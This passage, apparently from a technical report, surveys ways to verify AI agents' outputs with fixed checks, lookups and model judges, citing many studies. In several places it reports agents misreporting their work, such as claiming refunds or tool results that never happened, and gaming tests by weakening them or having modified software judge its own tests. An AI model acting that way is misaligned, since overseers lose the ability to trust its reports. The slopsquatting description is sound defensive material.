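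Small models can lose far more accuracy when a schema is enforced. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar calls. Every call was valid in both conditions, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% when the format was requested only in the prompt to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the errors were in the duration field. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking.

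The enforced version probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the order of the fields, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. A decoder that allows everything the model would have written does not change the output. Large models can lose accuracy too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing JSON cut the accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. A builder should compare the accuracy of the values with and without enforcement, since a dashboard that counts only valid output would show no problem in either case.

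Restricting a model to a list of permitted tools can make it call a tool when it should call none. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted three small Qwen models to ten tool names plus "None". The models chose the right tool more often when one was needed, but when none was suitable, accuracy fell in four of six comparisons, by as much as 29.5 points. The restriction also cut the answer to one line, which caused part of the change.

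### Checking shell commands before they run

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested fixed checks on actions that have no ready-made schema. The study used 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection of examples. The other 7,944 contained planted errors, divided equally among nonexistent programs, malformed syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options.

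The verifier had the shell parse the command without executing it, checked whether the program was on the machine, and compared each option, or *flag*, with those in the program's help text and manual. Together, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. They typically took under three milliseconds once the verifier had stored a program's flags.

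| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, ignoring ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks caught every planted error of the two types they target, which made up half of all planted errors. The flag check caused all 198 false rejections, each time because the verifier failed to find a real flag in the documentation. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two checks block a command and the flag check only issue a warning.

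Ignoring ambiguous flags (a single dash followed by several letters) removed some false rejections without lowering the catch rate. But none of the planted errors had that form, so the test could not have detected a drop in that rate.

Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid. If only 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, the full verifier would reject about ten valid commands for every invalid one it caught. Althoubi ran only 42 commands from a real model, all valid, and did all the testing on one Linux machine. The first two checks rejected no valid commands in the test, but in practice they can, because the program check doesn't recognize shortcuts that a user has defined in the shell.

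### Choosing formats that fail visibly

A coding agent can specify an edit by position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", or by quoting the old code along with its replacement. If somebody has inserted a line near the top of the file since the agent read it, the positional edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success. An edit that quotes the old code fails if that code is no longer there, and the agent can read the file again.

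Althoubi measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. The study set the correct result of each edit in advance, then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying the edit. The table gives the results for single edits after these changes.

| Edit format | Applied correctly | Refused | Applied wrongly without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
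| Search and replace, exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Search and replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |

Edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files after the lines shifted by one. Exact search and replace often failed to apply, but it never changed the wrong place. Approximate matching looks like the best compromise for edits with a single part. When an edit had several parts, there was less quoted text to identify each location, and the rate of silent errors rose to 39%. Naming the function to replace was also unsafe, since 12.7% of those edits changed a different function with the same name, even in unchanged files.

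The matching rule matters as well as the format. When the quoted text appeared more than once and the code took the first match, about 2% of exact edits went to the wrong place. Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts a unique match. Otherwise it accepts an approximate match only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and exceeds the next-best candidate's by 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

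A builder can design other tools the same way, requiring each action to include content that code can compare with its target. The refund call lists a kettle and a filter, so if order A20417 is for a toaster, the lookup can reject the call. A call with only an order number would have gone through. The extra content helps catch slips, but not cases where the agent copied every detail from the wrong order.

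### Where a model judge is still needed

A command to delete a folder can have valid syntax, a real program and valid flags, and still delete a folder the user wanted to keep. Judging whether a well-formed call serves the user's request often takes interpretation. SPARC, a component of *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), therefore checks a call's structure with fixed rules and uses model judges to assess whether the tool is appropriate and whether the conversation supports the argument values.

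The judge needs to see where the values came from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judges that received only recent steps, with each tool result cut to 1,000 characters. On one benchmark, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the cut had removed the source than when the value was visible. In a controlled test that hid the source of the right value but left a wrong value visible, all four of the judges tested tended to score the wrong value higher.

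Restoring the full history solved that problem for the three judges that could take it, but judges still tended to reject correct default values the user had not mentioned. A more effective remedy was to have another model read the full history, without seeing the proposed call, and write a reference listing what each value should be. With this reference, the judges in the controlled test ranked right values above wrong ones at least 98% of the time, but they depend on the reference being right. When Ma and colleagues showed judges passages that happened to contain a wrong value, three of the four accepted about half or more of the wrong values.

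Code can check an order number or an amount by comparing the proposed value with the independently written one. The judge then only has to decide whether the customer wanted a refund or was just asking how returns work.

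## Checking facts and results against databases, sources and system state

An order number can have the right format and still belong to another customer. To catch this kind of error, a check has to compare the agent's output with something outside it, such as an authoritative record for an identifier, the cited source for a claim, or the system's state after an action. Code can do much of this checking, but passing a check often proves less than people assume.

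### Looking up a citation

Language models often invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and measured fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 14.2% to 94.9%. The rates in finished papers are far lower. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that between 0.2% and 1.9% of all references in August 2025 were invented, depending on the collection of papers.

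The simplest check is whether a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, resolves. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested this and other methods on 1,119 references, some correct and the rest either invented or wrong in some details, such as listing another paper's authors. The DOI check caught only 22% of the faulty references, since a faulty reference may have no DOI or may have a real one from a different paper. The program bibtex-updater, which also compares the title, authors and venue with the publication's record, caught 82%.

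The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty. Kim and colleagues consider that share realistic for a conference.

| Method | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check | 22% | 4% | 4 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no lookups | 91% | 15% | 18 | 151 |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 84% | 41% | 17 | 403 |
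| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 19 | 468 |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 16 | 50 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 20 | 36 |

Giving a model judge access to lookups can make it worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call bibtex-updater as a tool, its false-flag rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. Kim and colleagues found that models with lookups tended to flag a reference as soon as one source returned no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. They recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details contradict a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

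The setup in the last row of the table avoids the problem by running the program first and sending the model only the references the program can't settle. Even then, almost two-thirds of the flags would be false. This result is a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

The models' error rates also changed over time. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the correct references in May and 15.4% in September. For papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than GPT-5.1's training data, the share of correct references that GPT-5.1 flagged rose from 41% to 76%.

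Wrongly flagging a reference as invented can amount to an accusation of misconduct. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) rejected submissions with confirmed invented references. Its automated checker had a significant false-positive rate, so at least three people reviewed every paper with a flagged reference. Some real references were flagged, for example, because authors had translated a foreign title into English.

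A pipeline can avoid many of these errors by not letting the model write the bibliographic details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a tool that fetches the entry from an authoritative source. The agent still has to identify the right paper, but it can't misspell an author's name or invent a page number.

### What a registry entry proves

Coding agents make a similar mistake when they sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist on PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, its counterpart for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. All five models invented the same 104 names.

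A name that fails the lookup can't be installed, but a successful lookup shows only that somebody registered the name. Anyone with an email address can do so, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. The lookup then succeeds and no longer blocks the installation.

Such registrations are rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

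*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) added a second check to the lookup. In runs with two Llama models, its detector flagged 179 package mentions. Half of the names were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have passed them. A flag means that a package's name or registry details looked suspicious, not that the package was malicious, and one of the flagged names belongs to a Mozilla project.

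The second check was a trained classifier, but 82% of its decision weight came from the number of maintainers and whether the entry linked to a GitHub page. A handwritten rule using two features worked as well. However, an attacker could add a link and a second maintainer. A stricter option is to let the agent install only packages from a company-approved list, at fixed versions. This blocks newly registered malware, but also any useful package that nobody has reviewed yet.

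Other lookups have the same limit. A lookup can show that a cited paper exists, but the paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. The builder has to work out what else must be true and check that separately.

### Missing and outdated records

A lookup can also fail when the agent is right. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references, and 4.9% had no match on the first attempt. Excluding non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%, before a further search in Google Scholar. Some references had no match even in papers written before language models were common, so they counted only the increase over that earlier rate as invented. This method can estimate how many references are invented, but it can't determine whether a particular reference is real.

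Churilov's own results changed when the records improved. Earlier versions of the study compared package names with lists from 2025. Checking the live registries and correcting other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

- 189 were correct import names that differed from the package's name. For example, Python code imports "cv2" from a package called "opencv-python".
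- 51 were packages that had existed all along.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept, so nobody could have installed or registered them.
- 12 were unclear cases or spelling variants.

A table of known aliases fixes the import-name problem, but the order of the steps matters for security. Raj and Sahu consult their table only after PyPI returns "not found", and the package the alias points to must then pass both checks. If the table came first, an attacker could register a fake package named "cv2", which the verifier would accept as a known alias.

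In the revised study, Churilov counted a name as absent only if two lookup methods both returned "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He recorded a timeout or server error as "unknown". Many programs treat any failed request as a "no", so a network fault can make them report an existing name as absent. An agent pipeline can't wait 12 hours, but it can use the same three outcomes ("found", "not found" and "unknown"), retry the unknown cases and store the time of each lookup.

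Asking a model is a poor substitute for checking a current record, especially when facts change. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and then on updated versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify a statement, they tended to accept both the old answer and the new one, because they had never been trained on a statement that the old one was no longer true.

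GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with weekly music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the stated position a week earlier or later.

Davidson and colleagues also give the example of two people who disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game. A table of results would settle the dispute. GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, accepted correct scores from that period 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If those errors are independent, it would accept only the correct score in about 70% of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88), both scores in about 10%, and neither in about 18%.

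### Whether a source supports a claim

Suppose an agent writes that a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in people over 65, and quotes "blood pressure fell by 12 points" from a trial report. A program can confirm that the report exists, that the quotation appears in it and that the number matches. All three checks pass even if everyone in the trial was under 50, so a person or a model judge has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

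In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately. Fourteen models answered 222 medical questions using four clinical guidelines and were told to support every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. A model judge then decided whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. The percentages are shares of all the claims each model made.

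| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

A pipeline that checks only the quotations would find almost no errors in Claude Opus 5's output, but the quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims and partly supported most of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So the guidelines usually supported what the model wrote, but it had quoted too little of the text to show this. In such cases, a pipeline can ask for a longer quotation instead of discarding the claim.

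If the check allows ellipses, a quotation can pass even when the cut reverses its meaning. For example, "did not, in most patients, reduce risk" can become "did ... reduce risk", and both fragments appear in the source. The judge should therefore see the complete source sentence.

The support figures depend on the accuracy of model judges, which varies widely between studies. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with a human annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of 101 claims from AI search answers, but the judges differed in strictness. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a second annotator, working on another sample, accepted, apparently because the model applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

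*GANDR* (2026) reports a much lower figure for a system that writes legal answers. A fixed check confirms that each citation resolves and has the right format. A model then gives each claim one of four labels for how well the citation supports it. On 131 claims where two law-trained annotators agreed, the model chose the same label 45.8% of the time. The annotators agreed on 88.5% of all the claims they labelled, so they could apply the labels fairly consistently.

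Part of the gap comes from the number of labels. The model and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about the type of fault. A pipeline that needs only "supported" or "not supported" would lose less accuracy, although a label such as "wrong source cited" would be more useful for fixing the error. The annotators agreed with the model on 15 of the 35 claims it gave that label.

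A builder needs people to label whether sources support claims to know how far to trust a judge on that question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that experts' overall rankings of AI-written research reports are best suited to comparing whole systems, and that testing a judge on a single criterion requires experts to assess that criterion directly. In their study, the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of the rankings, and the experts agreed with each other on only 55.0%.

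### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

An agent that answers questions from a database usually writes a query in a language such as SQL. If the query runs, then its syntax is valid, the tables and columns exist, and the agent has permission to read them, but the result can still be wrong.

Suppose a manager asks how much the company has refunded on orders for kitchen goods. One table lists refunds and another lists the items in each order. Order A, for a kettle and a filter, had a single refund of $45. Order B, for a toaster, had a refund of $30. The agent joins the tables by order number, keeps the kitchen items and adds up the refunds.

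| Order | Item | Refund on the order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Kettle | $45 |
| A | Filter | $45 |
| B | Toaster | $30 |

The query returns $120, but the company paid out only $75. The join repeated order A's refund for each item, and the database raised no error because the query was valid.

Code can catch this with a control total. Refunds on kitchen goods can't exceed all refunds, so the program adds up the refund table directly and rejects any larger answer. In a real company, though, refunds on other goods might raise the total enough to hide the double counting. A second check runs the query on a small made-up database for which a person has worked out the answer. That database must include an order with two items, because the faulty query gives the right answer when every order has only one.

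Other faults come from how the agent interprets the question. "Refunds in November" could mean refunds paid in November or refunds on orders placed in November, and a query for either would run and return a plausible total. An empty result may mean there were no refunds, or that the agent searched for "kitchen" when the database uses "Kitchenware". A model judge can compare the query with the question, but if the question is ambiguous, the agent should state which reading it used or ask which one is meant. For a question that comes up every week, a person can write and test the query once and let the agent supply only the dates.

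Having a second model write its own query helps if the two results differ. If they match, both queries may still contain the same mistake, such as not accounting for orders with several items.

### Reading the state after an action

An agent may report that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Gurram found that agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. A better check is to query the payment system, whose entries are attested fields, and compare the order, amount, destination and status with what the customer was due. A status of "pending" means the money hasn't arrived yet. If the refund call timed out, the program should read the record before trying again, because the first call may have gone through.

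The program should also check for unwanted changes. One desktop task in OpenComputer asks the agent to add staccato marks to four notes in a musical score and nowhere else. The program checks that the correct bar contains staccato marks, then confirms that the whole score has exactly four.

OpenComputer's programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, against 95 for a judge that worked from screenshots. Small errors are easy to miss in screenshots. In one example, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell instead of putting the words in adjacent cells. The sheet looked almost right, but a program reading the file could check which cell held which text. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with humans 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Because one wrong item is enough to fail a task, a small gap per item becomes a larger gap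 per task.

The comparison favours the programs in that *OpenComputer* left out 17 tasks with conditions that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes.

The programs also needed a lot of debugging. In 450 trial runs on easy tasks, the program and a model evaluator disagreed 159 times. The developers' system traced 76 of these disagreements to faults in the program and fixed 68 of them automatically. On the 120 human-scored tasks, the programs' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after such repairs. The judge's agreement was 79%, so the programs' lead grew from about six percentage points to 15. A team that writes state checks without testing them on real runs should expect a lead closer to six points.

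Some of these faults caused checks to reject correct work. In one run, an agent imported three photographs into darktable, then tagged and rated them as instructed. The check looked for the tags in a database file where the current version of darktable no longer keeps them. The query failed with a missing-table error, which the check counted as a missing tag, so four of the ten conditions failed. The model evaluator had judged all ten satisfied based on the screenshots, and this disagreement revealed the fault. A state check should report "unable to check" when its own query fails, just as a package lookup shouldn't treat a timeout as proof that the package doesn't exist.

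Checking only the most important condition can miss unfinished work. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of a task's checks on average, but it passed all of them on only 68.3% of tasks.

### Recalculating a spreadsheet

Sometimes the state needs recomputing before it can be checked, as with spreadsheets. Agents often edit workbooks through a code library that writes formulas without calculating them, so an agent can save a formula that looks right and never see the value it produces.

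The business analyst that Dastidar evaluated, a product of the company Leni, handles this in five steps:

1. A large model, Claude Opus 4.6, edits and saves the workbook.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula.
3. Separate code reads the resulting values back from the file.
4. A small model that the company trained for this purpose compares the values with the task.
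5. If the small model flags a problem, the large model attempts a repair and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

LibreOffice supplies the values, but a model still decides whether they are right, so the loop combines a fixed check with a model judge.

On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for the large model alone. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points, and the recalculation loop for the other 1.5. This split is approximate because the score for the model alone came from a public leaderboard run with a three-line prompt.

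The loop ran on 397 tasks:

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model passed it** | 357 | 32 |
| **Small model flagged it** | 0 | 8, of which 6 repaired |

The loop caught eight of the 40 wrong workbooks, or 20%, and repaired six of those, or 75%. In the reliability formula, multiplying a 10% error rate by 0.20 and 0.75 gives the same gain of 1.5 points. The loop did no visible damage, because it raised no false alarms in 357 correct workbooks. Catching the 32 wrong workbooks it missed could add up to eight points, whereas repairing the two it flagged but didn't fix would add only half a point.

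Dastidar also tried having the large model compare the values in its own workbook, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This fits the evidence that models overlook their own errors, but it comes from a single run, and the numbers are small enough for chance to matter. Two full runs of the system, one of them disrupted by server downtime, had different outcomes on 11 tasks. The small model may have done better because it had not written the workbook or because it had special training for the comparison. Dastidar did not test a large model from another company, which would have helped separate these explanations.

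The company does not yet know why the loop missed the other 32 errors. Dastidar expects that comparing values by fixed rules would have caught many of them. That would work where the task states what a cell should contain, but many spreadsheet requests don't state the expected value, so someone has to work it out.

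## Checking code with compilers and tests

Programmers can check much of an agent's code without calling another model, because compilers, type checkers and test runners already exist for most languages.

Suppose the refund desk has to divide a refund equally among customers who shared the cost of an order. An agent writes this Python function, which works in whole cents:

```python
def split_refund(total_cents: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
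    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The function has a bug. If it splits 1,000 cents among three people, each gets 333 cents and the last cent disappears.

### From parsing to a trusted implementation

The table lists seven checks, from the least demanding to the most. It assumes that every example in the project's tests divides evenly.

| Check | What a pass rules out | Result for `split_refund` |
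|---|---|---|
| Parse | Malformed code, such as a missing bracket | Pass |
| Compile and type-check | Undefined names and mismatched types | Pass |
| Lint | Known suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable | Pass |
| Existing tests | Wrong results on inputs the project already tests | Pass |
| New tests | Wrong results on the newly chosen inputs | Pass, unless an input leaves a remainder |
| Property-based tests | Violations of a stated rule on the generated inputs | Fail |
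| Comparison with a trusted implementation | Different results on the inputs tried | Fail |

Parsing confirms only that the code follows the language's grammar. A compiler for a language such as Java or Rust also checks that names exist and types match, and Python programmers use a separate type checker for this. The agent's function passes the type check despite the missing cent, because it divides with `//`, which rounds down to a whole number, and its first line declares a list of whole numbers. The type checker would have rejected the function if the agent had used `/`, which can produce fractions.

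A *linter* searches code for patterns that often indicate a mistake. It would have issued a warning if the agent had calculated the remainder and then not used it, but the agent never calculated it, so the linter had nothing to flag.

The project's one existing test splits 4,500 cents among three people and expects 1,500 each. The function passes, and a coverage report shows 100% because the test runs every line. But a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour the change affects, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of how 33 studies and audits decided whether a code fix was right.

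The agent then adds a test that splits 3,000 cents between two people, and the function passes again. A test with 1,000 cents and three people would expose the bug only if its author works out the right answer independently. If the agent runs the function and copies its output of 333, 333 and 333 into the test as the expected result, the test records the bug as correct behaviour.

A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. The rule here is that the shares must add up to the refund. The library soon finds a failure and reduces it to a simple case, such as one cent split between two people, who both get nothing. The test's author still has to define which inputs are valid. For example, the function crashes if the number of people is zero, which is a bug only if the rest of the program can pass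 it zero.

Suppose the agent fixes the bug by adding the remainder to the last person's share. The shares now add up, but splitting 1,000 cents among seven people gives six of them 142 cents and the last one 148. An older function that the accounts department trusts gives six people 143 cents and the last one 142. Comparing two implementations' results on the same inputs is called *differential testing*. It can show that the results differ, but whether the difference matters depends on the refund policy.

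Wu and colleagues warn that comparing code with a reference can reject a valid alternative. In one study they review, the code in 45 of 177 correct fixes differed from the developer's fix, and some fixes changed a different part of the program. Even a function that gives the same outputs as the reference on thousands of inputs might differ on the next one, and ruling that out requires a proof.

All these results depend on the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of an early repair system that worked on the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The modified interpreter helped judge whether its own tests had passed. A builder should run the tests from code the agent can't change and log which tests ran, which were skipped and how each one ended. Otherwise, a run that skipped every test could look like a success.

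### Who writes the tests

An agent that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake in its code and its tests. If it takes "divide equally" to mean that everyone must get exactly the same amount, it may write a faulty function and a test that expects 333, 333 and 333, which the function then passes. Asking the same model for more tests may only produce more tests with the same mistake.

Tests that existed before the task began can't reflect the agent's misreading of the requirement, but they rarely cover new behaviour. A builder can fill this gap by having a person or another model write tests from the requirement alone, before seeing the agent's code. Wu and colleagues distinguish whether the agent could see the tests from whether the test writer relied on the same interpretation as the agent. Tests hidden from the agent can still repeat its mistake if the same model wrote them.

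For a bug fix, the most useful new test is often a *reproduction test*, which fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. *Regression tests* check that everything else still works. A reproduction test that passes on one correct fix may still reject a different correct fix or pass a bad one, so *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests on several correct and incorrect fixes for the same problem.

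Models often fail to write useful reproduction tests. In *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a project on training and checking coding agents, many generated tests passed on the buggy code, so they had not reproduced the problem. Many others failed even on the developers' own fix, mainly because the tests had bugs.

### How well agents check their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents choose and use such checks. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. For each run, they identified the first complete solution, rebuilt the system as it stood then, ran the benchmark's tests on it and compared the results with those of the agent's checks.

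The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. Their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and 92.65% of the errors they reported were real. But only 51.52% of the solutions that passed these checks were correct, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. These figures are averages across the ten models, four of which appear in the table.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
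|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

These agents checked their work by running programs, compiling code, querying services and inspecting files, so the weakness lies partly in which checks they chose. Luo and colleagues counted even a narrow check as a pass if it gave the expected result, so an agent that confirmed that its output file existed had "passed" its solution even if the contents were wrong.

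One example is a script that waits for a database to start. The agent wrote its own code to split the database address into parts. Before finishing, it tried an address that included a port number, and the code mistook the host and port for the name of the database. The agent switched to an existing library and checked again. The faulty script would have passed both a syntax check and a test with a simpler address.

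A pass was also weak evidence of correctness because most of the agents' first solutions were wrong. On average, 31.93% were correct, and 90.25% of the correct ones passed the agents' checks. If 90% had been correct and the checks had the same error rates, about 95% of the solutions that passed would have been correct.

The four models with the best final results detected a smaller share of their errors than the other six. Their remaining mistakes may be subtler, which would fit Iyengar's finding that tests miss more of a stronger model's errors. But these four models repaired errors much more successfully, and repair success correlated closely with final accuracy across all ten models (r = 0.98).

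The detection figures cover only the first round of checks, up to the first repair. Detecting 61% of wrong solutions and repairing 49% of those would raise accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but it rose by 25, so agents probably corrected some errors later that the first round had missed. An error visible in the output counted as detected even if the agent overlooked it, so some of the failed repairs may be errors the agent never noticed.

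Three language models labelled the runs, and each got between 77% and 87% of the labels right on 20 runs that people had reviewed. All the agents also used the same software for running commands, and they might have checked differently with another setup.

Training can improve how an agent checks and repairs its work. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's continuations. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training on complete runs by the stronger model raised it to only 55.1%, possibly because those runs rarely contain the kinds of mistakes the small model makes.

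### Choosing among several patches

An agent can also write several candidate fixes, or *patches*, and have a verifier choose one. Jain and colleagues compared ways of choosing a patch, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which all come from open-source Python projects. Their agent wrote 26 patches for each issue. The benchmark counts an issue as resolved if the chosen patch passes a set of hidden tests.

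One verifier discarded patches that did worse on the project's regression tests, then counted how many generated tests each remaining patch passed. The other, a language model trained on successful and failed attempts, read the patch and the record of the agent's work and returned a score between 0 and 1.

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% |
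| Tests | 43.7% |
| Trained model | 42.8% |
| Trained model and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Trained model, regression tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Always a correct patch if there is one | 64.4% |

Tests provide direct evidence because they run the code, but they often can't distinguish between candidate patches. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-scoring correct and incorrect patches. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

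The trained model can distinguish between patches that pass the same tests, but it relies heavily on the agent's account of its own work. When Jain and colleagues gave it only the patch, the share of issues resolved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. For one wrong patch that the model accepted, its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked.

The combined method first shortlists patches by the model's scores, which limits the damage from toxic tests. It then ranks them by the number of tests passed and uses the model's scores to break ties. Without the shortlist, the result was 49.8%.

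Extra tests can also be a better use of money than extra patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the share of issues resolved from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, usually at a lower cost.

### When tests are scarce or expensive

Running tests requires a working environment with the right libraries and services, which can take a lot of work to build for an old or unusual project. Two later studies give reasons to use a model instead. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict, from the record of an agent's work, whether its patch would pass the tests.

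In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore the project and write a checklist for each issue. The checklist covered whether the patch met the request, stayed within scope, avoided shortcuts such as weakening tests, and would run properly. Another model then marked each patch against the checklist without running any code.

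Both studies compared their methods with tests that models had written. The first chose among 32 patches per issue and the second among 16.

| Study and model that wrote the patches | One patch | Chosen by generated tests | Chosen by the model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
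| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

These results show that choosing with a good model can work better than choosing with mediocre generated tests, but not that it can work better than using a project's own thorough test suite. Shum and colleagues also labelled their training examples by running tests, so a team needs working environments to train such a verifier, even if it can run the verifier without them.

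*SWE-RM* succeeded partly because it could read complete records of the attempts. When its context window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, the share of attempts it could score rose from 12.5% to 100%, and the share of issues resolved rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

A verifier that is good at picking the best of several patches may still be unreliable at deciding whether a single patch is good enough. Shum and colleagues found two verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One gave most correct patches high scores and most wrong ones low scores, while the other's scores for the two groups overlapped. A coding agent trained with the first verifier improved steadily, but training with the second collapsed. A builder who wants to reject patches that score below, say, 0.8 needs to check how often patches above that score are correct.

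Tests still added information. An agent trained with both test results and *SWE-RM*'s scores resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that checklists and generated tests worked better together than separately.

For 16 patches, the checklist method cost about $0.29 per issue and the generated tests about $0.52. Writing the checklist cost $0.245, compared with $0.499 for writing the tests, but marking each patch cost $0.003, compared with $0.001 for running the tests. At those prices, the tests would become cheaper once an issue had more than about 127 patches. Writing the checklists from the issue description alone, without access to the code, lowered the results by 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points for the two models.

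The checklists gave low scores to some patches that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. GPT-5 reviewed a sample of these objections and judged 54% useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. The rest were mostly redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. A checklist failure on a patch that passes its tests therefore justifies looking at the patch again, but not rejecting it automatically.

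### Tests that accept bad patches

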